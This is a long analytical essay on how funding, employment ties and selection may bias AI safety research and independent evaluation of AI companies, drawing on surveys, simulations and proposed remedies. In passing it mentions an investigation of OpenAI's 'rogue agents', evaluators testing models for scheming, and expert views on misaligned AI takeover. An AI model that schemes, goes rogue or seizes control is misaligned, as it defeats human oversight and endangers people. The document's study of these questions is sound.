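Surveys that compare researchers at companies with those at universities have mostly found small differences. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, people in industry and people in academia gave the same median probability, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But the survey went to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and few of them study alignment. "Industry" also covers many firms that don't build the most capable models.

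O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024 in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Existential risk was not among the differences they listed between sectors. Only about 3% of all respondents named it as their main worry. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about misinformation.

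A comparison that separates out safety researchers gives a much larger gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered. Most came from a single fellowship programme. The survey also grouped people by kind of work, not employer, so the safety researchers could include people at AI companies.

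Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and concluded that better explanations of those ideas might help. That conclusion assumes that learning about the ideas makes experts more worried. Selection would produce the same pattern if people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about its dangers. Both explanations also fit a result from the 2023 survey. Among people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it only a little.

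The clearest differences between individual employers come from a small 2021 survey. A researcher at MIRI, the pessimistic research group, contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. In one question, the researcher asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents from MIRI gave an average of 80%, and those from OpenAI about 21%.

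Only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, but their answers raised the average among the 27 people who named any employer from about 28% to 37%. The survey can't show whether MIRI's staff had seen better arguments, had joined because they were already pessimistic, or had persuaded one another.

Another survey from about the same time asked a similar group about existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse. The average was 23%, even though the question covered more ways for things to go wrong. Only one respondent to this survey named MIRI. The survey also offered 14 possible answers below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. If the two surveys had been five years apart, someone might have mistaken the difference for a change of opinion.

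Self-selected audiences can create an even larger false trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before it began. The average on a nearly identical question in the 2023 survey was 16.2%. AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event about human extinction are not a typical sample.

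### Following the same people

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids much of this. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a survey every month, which began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute records the experts' affiliations, gives more weight to kinds of expert who were less likely to respond, and pays participants partly according to the accuracy of their forecasts.

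The panel's first three surveys found no systematic differences between industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that the median AI company employee and the median academic economist both expected annual US economic growth of 2.5%. These results make it less likely that company staff simply expect a different technological future. But they concern the speed and effects of AI progress, and people who agree about both could still disagree about whether anyone can control the result.

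In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) answered both times. Among these repeat respondents, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so entry and exit can't explain that rise. Among all participants, 15% raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so most of the large changes cancelled out.

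The same method could measure changes in alignment researchers' estimates of risk. The panel would need a fresh sample of the field each year, because following only the original members would show when people change their minds but miss newcomers. It would also need to keep following people who leave, or the most worried members could disappear from the data when they resign.

Honest answers may be hard to get. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one participant described unintentionally giving unusually low estimates to people who might find high ones off-putting. A company's employees could have stronger reasons for caution, and recording their employer makes them easier to identify. An outside body could hold the names and publish only group results, but that would give little anonymity to people in a group of five.

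The survey's funding can also raise doubts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought effective altruist money might have influenced the wording of the 2023 survey's questions about extinction. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Keeping the wording constant would remove one source of false trends, but a slanted question could still skew the answers every year.

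A baseline can be small. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what would reduce the risk. Seven accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Someone could now put the same questions to the same people and ask those whose answers had changed why. The group was not representative, however, because everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available.

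People's explanations for changing their minds would be more convincing if they had said beforehand what evidence would persuade them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two camps, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%. The participants named in advance the evidence that would change their minds. If that evidence appears and their views change as they predicted, that is good evidence of learning. If their views change without it, or only after they change employers, another explanation becomes more likely.

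### Testing funders and topics

Unlike surveys of researchers, an experiment could show whether funders prefer a conclusion or something that tends to accompany it, such as practical usefulness. The experimenters would write two versions of a grant application with the same method, budget and applicant. In one, a pilot study finds that a safeguard usually works, and in the other that it usually fails. Each reviewer would receive one version at random.

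A difference in approval might still be reasonable, because a failing safeguard may deserve more study than a working one. The designers could therefore compare reviewers with ties to AI companies to reviewers without them. If only the first group favoured the reassuring version, the project's value would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

The experiment would need about 385 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 40%. Alignment research has few grant-makers, so each would probably have to score several applications. They might behave better than usual if they knew about the experiment, but even if it were kept secret, they might realise that an applicant was made up. The experiment would also miss people who never apply because they expect to be rejected.

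An audit of industry ties by topic, like the one Bak-Coleman and colleagues made of social media research, needs nobody's cooperation. For alignment research, the auditors would classify papers by threat model and remedy, then record the dates of their authors' jobs, grants and collaborations. Companies may have selected authors who worked on industry-compatible topics before their first tie, whereas influence is more likely for authors who moved to those topics afterwards. Timing isn't conclusive, because some will have changed topic in the hope of a grant, and others will have needed company access for work they had already chosen. The audit would also need to include people without ties whose work stopped, since a list of published papers overrepresents those who continued.

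### When funding changes suddenly

A sudden gain or loss of funding can show how funding affects a field if the cause is unrelated to the field's evidence. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 nearly met this condition. Its founder's charitable fund had been paying for work on long-term risks, including AI safety, and the grants stopped for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. If the groups that lost funding were more worried than the rest, their decline would have lowered the field's average estimate of the risk without any new evidence.

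OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and many people changed their minds about AI, so a simple comparison of 2022 with 2023 would mix the effects of the two events. Comparing groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that didn't would be better, because both saw ChatGPT. Even then, FTX hadn't chosen its grantees at random, and other donors rescued some of them. A fall in Meta's share price in 2022 also reduced the fortune behind Open Philanthropy. Studying the collapse could show whether losing money changes the make-up of a field, but not whether donors favour particular conclusions, because the grants stopped regardless of what their recipients believed.

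The sale of Anthropic's shares in 2026 gives researchers time to prepare, which the FTX collapse didn't. Before the limits on employees' shares ease in spring 2027, researchers could record every safety organisation's budget, staff, recommendations and estimates of risk, and publish their predictions. They should start soon, because charities that expect donations may already be hiring.

The cause of this shock is less independent of the evidence, however, because news that AI has become more capable can raise both the value of the shares and people's estimates of danger. Organisations that refuse money from AI companies and their staff would provide an imperfect comparison, since these organisations may have been more critical to begin with.

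### Do the accurate people prosper?

If a field learns well, people whose predictions come true should gain influence. One could score researchers' past forecasts and see whether the more accurate researchers later obtained more money and students. If researchers with reassuring conclusions did better regardless of their accuracy, that would be evidence of selection.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how far this test can go at present. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, though, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so there were good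 forecasters among both the worried and the unworried.

Forecasting scores could still show whether funders reward accuracy about near-term events. It isn't yet possible to use them to judge whose long-term views deserve more trust, and nobody will be able to score a correct prediction of extinction.

### Three predictions about money

The critic in the effective altruism movement who warned about staff donations in 2026 also made three predictions for the next five years:

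- Money from Anthropic shares will come to dominate non-profit funding for AI safety, with a share above 40%.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on the most advanced AI development will grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR obtains substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

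The critic would admit being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The first prediction is about dependence on one funding source. Such dependence makes selection possible but doesn't show that it has happened. The prediction's threshold also allows it to be correct even when half of the condition for being wrong is met. This would happen if Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the money and sources outside the industry supplied 55%.

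The third prediction concerns a single organisation, METR, whose budget could change for many reasons, as the critic acknowledges. METR's rule against industry money might also slow its growth. The exception for outside money makes the prediction even harder to refute.

The second is the most useful, because it checks whether an organisation's success depends on what it recommends. But it is too easy to pass. Even if funders had no preference, groups that favour binding limits would grow more slowly than average about half the time by chance. A stricter version would specify how large the gap must be and classify organisations by what they had published before the new funding arrived. Otherwise, a group that dropped its demand for binding limits to attract donors would be counted in the faster-growing category, and the donors' influence on it would be mistaken for selection.

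Even a large gap could reflect learning if donors had found good reasons to think binding limits unnecessary. In that case, donors without AI shares should lose interest too, and some of the organisations' own staff should change their minds and be able to explain why. If only donors with AI shares avoid these organisations, and the organisations' staff and other donors have not changed their views, selection is the better explanation.

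## Which institutional changes would reduce the bias?

Selection biases a field when researchers' success depends on what they conclude, students inherit their teachers' views, and evidence corrects the result too slowly. A remedy can address any of these conditions. Most proposals address the first by changing who gets funding or jobs, and most of the evidence for them comes from simulations.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far |
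|---|---|---|
| Public grants that ignore company-funded work | Who gets ahead | Simulation |
| Grants by lottery | Who gets ahead | Simulations |
| Random audits of laboratories | Who gets ahead | Simulation |
| Judges from other disciplines | Who gets ahead | Models |
| Company money that others spend | Who gets ahead | Long use in air pollution research, without a controlled test |
| Guaranteed access to data and AI models | How fast evidence corrects | Draft rules and voluntary schemes |
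| Disclosure of ties | How readers weigh the evidence | Wide use, with many gaps |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | How fast evidence corrects | Voluntary trials since autumn 2026 |

The usual rules on industry money can protect a researcher from influence, but they leave companies free to choose whom they pay. Holman and Bruner discuss a guidance document that recommends protecting whistle-blowers, guaranteeing freedom to publish, seeking several funders and having a third party oversee the work. In the heart drug case, however, there was no misconduct to report, dissenters attended the conferences, and the FDA oversaw the process.

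### Independent money

In Holman and Bruner's simulation of a harmful drug, a public funder's grants made the research community considerably more reliable when the funder ignored the company's trials. The grants made matters worse when the funder rewarded productivity that company money had paid for.

Each of the 20 scientists starts with 50 to 100 trials per round. The company adds 20 trials for anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 49%, and the public funder supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials.

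The two rules have opposite effects because only one counts company-funded trials toward a public grant. Half of the scientists run more than 75 trials without help, which is enough to qualify. If the company's 20 extra trials count, its scientists qualify if they started above 55, so 90% of them get a grant. Without public grants, the company's scientists run an average of 95 trials and the others 75, a ratio of 1.27. If a public grant pays for 100 trials, counting company trials raises the ratio to 185/125, or 1.48, while ignoring them lowers it to 145/125, or 1.16, which reduces the company's effect without removing it.

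Something similar may have happened in cardiology, where many of the researchers with industry money also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that Holman and Bruner never explain how a public funder would know who had taken industry money. In the simulation, the funder is assumed to know. With the numbers above, public grants narrow the gap only if the funder recognises at least two-thirds of the company's scientists. If it recognises fewer, the grants widen the gap, because too many unrecognised company scientists qualify through company trials. In social media research, well under half of the articles with industry ties disclosed them.

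The rule would be harder still to apply to alignment research, because companies often support researchers with a salary, computing power or early access to a model. A funder would have to guess how many papers a researcher would have written without that support. It would also have to ignore some excellent work, and Holman and Bruner acknowledge that the rule might face opposition.

### Leaving some of it to chance

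A funder that chooses at random doesn't need to know about anyone's ties. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tested a random funder in their simulation of 100 scientists, alongside the company that learns whom to pay. When only the random funder gave money, the scientists settled on the truth. With both funders, they took longer to agree and in some runs never did, but the company needed a more diverse community to pull them to the wrong side.

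How well this works depends on how much money is allocated at random. In the earlier example with very diverse methods (a standard deviation of 0.2), about 46% of company-funded studies supported the truth, compared with 55% of studies chosen at random. If the random funder pays for half of the scientists in each cycle, about 51% of all studies support the truth. If it pays for only a quarter, 49.5% do, and the field drifts towards the company's answer. A lottery that is small relative to company budgets would probably achieve little.

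Random funding also reproduces a field's existing mix of methods. In this simulation, methods on average point toward the truth. But if three-quarters of a field relied on a misleading surrogate, about three-quarters of the lottery winners would too.

Most proposed funding lotteries would admit only applications that meet a quality standard. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Correction to ‘Open science and modified funding lotteries’*, simulated lotteries among proposals that pass a threshold for methodological rigour. These lotteries reduced the rate of false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results and improved peer review. Without funding that targeted rigour, the changes at journals could still make the published literature more reliable, but were less likely to improve research methods.

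The filter would be less effective against industrial selection. Company-funded drug trials met the usual standards of quality at least as often as other trials, so they would pass, and so would an independent trial with the same misleading surrogate. With the lottery, a reassuring conclusion can't improve an application's chances once it has passed the filter. The lottery would need to limit entries per applicant, however, because a group with company money can afford to write more applications and so increase its chances of winning.

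Lotteries also add drift. Suppose two schools of thought submit equal numbers of good proposals and the lottery makes ten grants. One school will get at least seven grants in about a third of rounds. With 100 grants, a split of 70 to 30 or worse would happen less than once in 10,000 rounds. A field with only a few large grants to give should therefore divide them into smaller ones or balance the draw between schools.

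### Audits and outside judges

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, penalties for failed replications didn't stop research methods from getting worse, partly because any one paper was unlikely to be checked. Audits examine laboratories rather than individual papers, and Barnett, Zardo and Graves argued from a simulation in 2018 that random audits could be an affordable way to improve research.

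Smaldino and McElreath's model allows a rough estimate of what audits could do. A careful laboratory (effort 75) publishes about eight papers in a lifetime of 100 steps. Suppose auditors pick one of the 100 laboratories at random in each step, repeat eight of its studies, and close it if five or more findings are false. A laboratory then has a 63% chance of at least one audit in its lifetime, far higher than the chance that replicators would test any particular paper. The auditors would close about 79% of the careless laboratories (effort 15) they audited, but also about 12% of the careful ones. The audits would take eight replications per step, compared with up to 50 in the scheme that failed.

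This arithmetic assumes that a repeated study always reveals the truth, which it won't if the method is biased. An auditor who repeated Morganroth's studies would have counted the same extra heartbeats and found the same drop. Audits correct carelessness, so they wouldn't affect a company that selects careful researchers with a method that suits it.

Someone from another discipline is more likely to ask why cardiologists are counting heartbeats at all. Smaldino and O'Connor have used models to argue that contact with neighbouring disciplines can help better methods spread into a field whose own reviewers prefer what they know. Akerlof and Michaillat's model of two paradigms gives an idea of how much outside judgement would be needed. With a power of 50%, the better paradigm had to start with 22% of the tenured posts to survive. Suppose that outsiders who favour neither side, but judge work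 as well as the insiders, decide some of the appointments:

| Share of decisions outsiders make | Share of posts the better paradigm needs |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| A quarter | 13% |
| Half | Any |

But if the outsiders can't tell good work from bad and accept both kinds of candidate equally often, the figure stays at 22% unless they make every decision, in which case the outcome is left to chance. So the remedy works only if the outsiders are both competent and detached. Such people can be hard to find in alignment research, since much of the knowledge of how companies train their models stays inside the companies.

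Few of these proposals do much about students inheriting their methods. A fellowship could rotate its students through groups with different methods before they settle on one. In the ten-group example, selection stalled at 54% when half of the students chose a method independently, so rotation might help more than it seems to. Neither simulation of industrial selection includes it.

### Company money that others spend

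The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, takes money from the makers of the products it studies but doesn't let them choose the researchers. According to testimony for the institute before the House Science Committee, it grew out of disputes in the 1970s between vehicle manufacturers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over the health science behind the Clean Air Act. The agency's head and company chief executives discussed a better arrangement, and the institute opened in 1980. The Health Effects Institute describes its structure as follows:

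1. The EPA and the worldwide motor vehicle industry provide balanced core funding.
2. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
3. The board appoints a Research Committee, without the sponsors' approval, and this committee selects projects by open competition.
4. A separate Review Committee, which the board appoints in the same way, examines the results.
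5. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, with the Review Committee's commentary.

This prevents a car maker from selecting scientists by method, as the company does in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Publishing everything also makes it harder to circulate only the convenient findings. However, sponsors contribute to the institute's five-year plan, so they may still affect which questions it studies, which is enough for industrial distraction. People with strong views in either direction are also unlikely to sit on the board, since both sides must accept it.

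In the institute's early years, when the EPA and 24 manufacturers jointly funded it, Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, for a review. *Air Quality Standards* (GAO, 1986) covers the institute's structure, the quality and credibility of its research, its value for money and its success in reducing disputes. The EPA and manufacturers are old opponents, yet both have kept funding the institute for more than forty years, which suggests that both find its results credible. This is weaker evidence that the results are unbiased. Testing for bias would require comparing the institute's findings on a pollutant with those of studies that only companies or only the government had funded.

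Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Health Effects Institute is similar, but its main sponsors have included a government agency as well as industry from the start. A fund that companies start through their own association would need some other check on their influence, because otherwise they could shape its rules before anyone else joined.

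*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects fees from companies and decides which auditor examines which company. Assigning the auditors matters most for selection. If two of ten auditors are lenient and companies can choose, those two may get most of the work, hire most of the staff and train most of the next generation of auditors. They would get only about a fifth of the work if the clearinghouse assigned audits by lot. But the fees are opt-in, so a company that fears a strict auditor could presumably stay out.

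### Access and disclosure

Funding is of limited use to researchers who don't have access to the product they study. *What, Me Worry?* cites studies in which industry-funded academics were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data, methods or materials. In AI, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and not much time. They proposed a common way to describe types and levels of access, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best current AI assessments don't draw extensively on non-public information, whereas independent auditors in older industries routinely do.

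When access to a model is voluntary, a company can give it to researchers it likes and refuse the rest, who then have less to publish. A legal right of access would prevent this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, draft EU rules from April would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on, and anything else the company's own employees can reach. The AI Act itself mentions only access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. But the power would belong to the Commission, so university researchers would benefit only if the Commission brought them in.

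Disclosing funding is much cheaper, and it helps readers who know how to use the information. In the earlier example, seven of the 20 scientists used a method that makes the drug look better than it is, and company money raised the drug's pooled success rate from 48.5% to 50.6%. A reader who knew which trials the company had paid for could exclude them and recover the 48.5% rate, which is below the 50% rate without the drug.

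But newcomers keep copying the productive scientists. Once 11 of the 20 scientists use the flattering method, the pooled rate is 50.5%, even if the company has stopped paying and everyone runs the same number of trials. Nobody then has a financial tie to declare, so a reader who checks every declaration will still reach the wrong answer. Cardiology was in roughly this position when researchers without industry money adopted the surrogate.

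Disclosure rules may also affect who takes industry money. *What, Me Worry?* reports that academics work with industry less often at universities with stricter rules on declaring conflicts. That could weaken industrial selection, or it could leave companies with the academics who mind the rules least.

### Who can evaluate an AI company?

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR such access, and said evaluators shouldn't hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of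 assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had already published an open letter on how this should work. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), first appeared with over 100 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The count later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance*. (Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded the forum and chairs it.) The signatories set five conditions:

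- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited and temporary redactions.
- Companies don't retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
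- Evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Requiring that funding continue after unfavourable findings comes closest to addressing selection. A ban on tying payment to findings is easier to write but does less. Winkle's sponsors didn't need to tie payment to findings, because they could cancel his contracts after he found that the heart drugs were dangerous. A company that dislikes an evaluation can likewise comply fully with its agreement and invite a different evaluator the next year.

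Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the audit of social media research, sharply objected to the letter in November. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the forum's money and staff and found that many of its members drew on the same few sources. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, had worked for OpenAI, for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism and for research groups that the movement funds. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

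He anticipated the reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He wrote that his point was about structure and public trust, whatever anyone's intentions. He applied METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

The links he found could produce a composition effect, since evaluators who share a background and funders may hold similar views from the start. The links don't show that this effect has made evaluations more lenient, and METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are evidence against the simplest version of that claim. But even an unbiased field can lose public trust, and an evaluation that few outsiders believe will do little to correct anyone.

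Five days later he turned to the rules themselves. The forum's standard, AEF-1, comes with a checklist for declaring conflicts. In Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he compared it with the rules of medical and scientific journals and listed several gaps:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time. It has no question about recent jobs or pending offers, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, which METR disclosed, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No".
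- An evaluator must declare a competitor's stake but may still do the work. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. (Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls it.)
- No rule can remove the hope of being invited back.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's rogue agents is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that auditing rules would generally treat an accountant as conflicted if she had dated or lived with the people whose books she was checking.

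Evaluators have adopted different rules on taking money from AI companies. METR takes none from the leading ones. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, lets it accept money from AI developers, even for evaluations, but requires it to disclose the funding. The policy also bars anyone from evaluating a developer in which they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest. As of that update, Transluce had done no paid evaluations. In 2025 it received nothing from the companies themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts.

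Publishing those percentages is unusually candid and would let outsiders check whether the figures rise or fall after a critical report. But the figures include only gifts from people who were working for a developer when they gave. They would omit a gift from someone who had left Anthropic the month before with a fortune in shares, or a grant from a foundation whose founder had invested in the company. Unrestricted gifts protect Transluce's editors from instructions, but donors still choose which evaluators to support, and the evaluators they choose will grow.

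Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming, proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a company's own safety claims. This would give each evaluation a clear result, but it would also let the company set much of the agenda, because evaluators might not examine dangers about which it has made no claim.

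Stricter rules on staff would have a drawback too, since a four-year ban on former employees would exclude some of the people who know best where to look. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from cardiology that could serve as a compromise. When American heart associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. Similarly, an evaluator could let someone who recently left OpenAI help design the tests but leave the verdict to colleagues. The company would still decide which evaluators to invite, unless a body like the proposed clearinghouse chose them.
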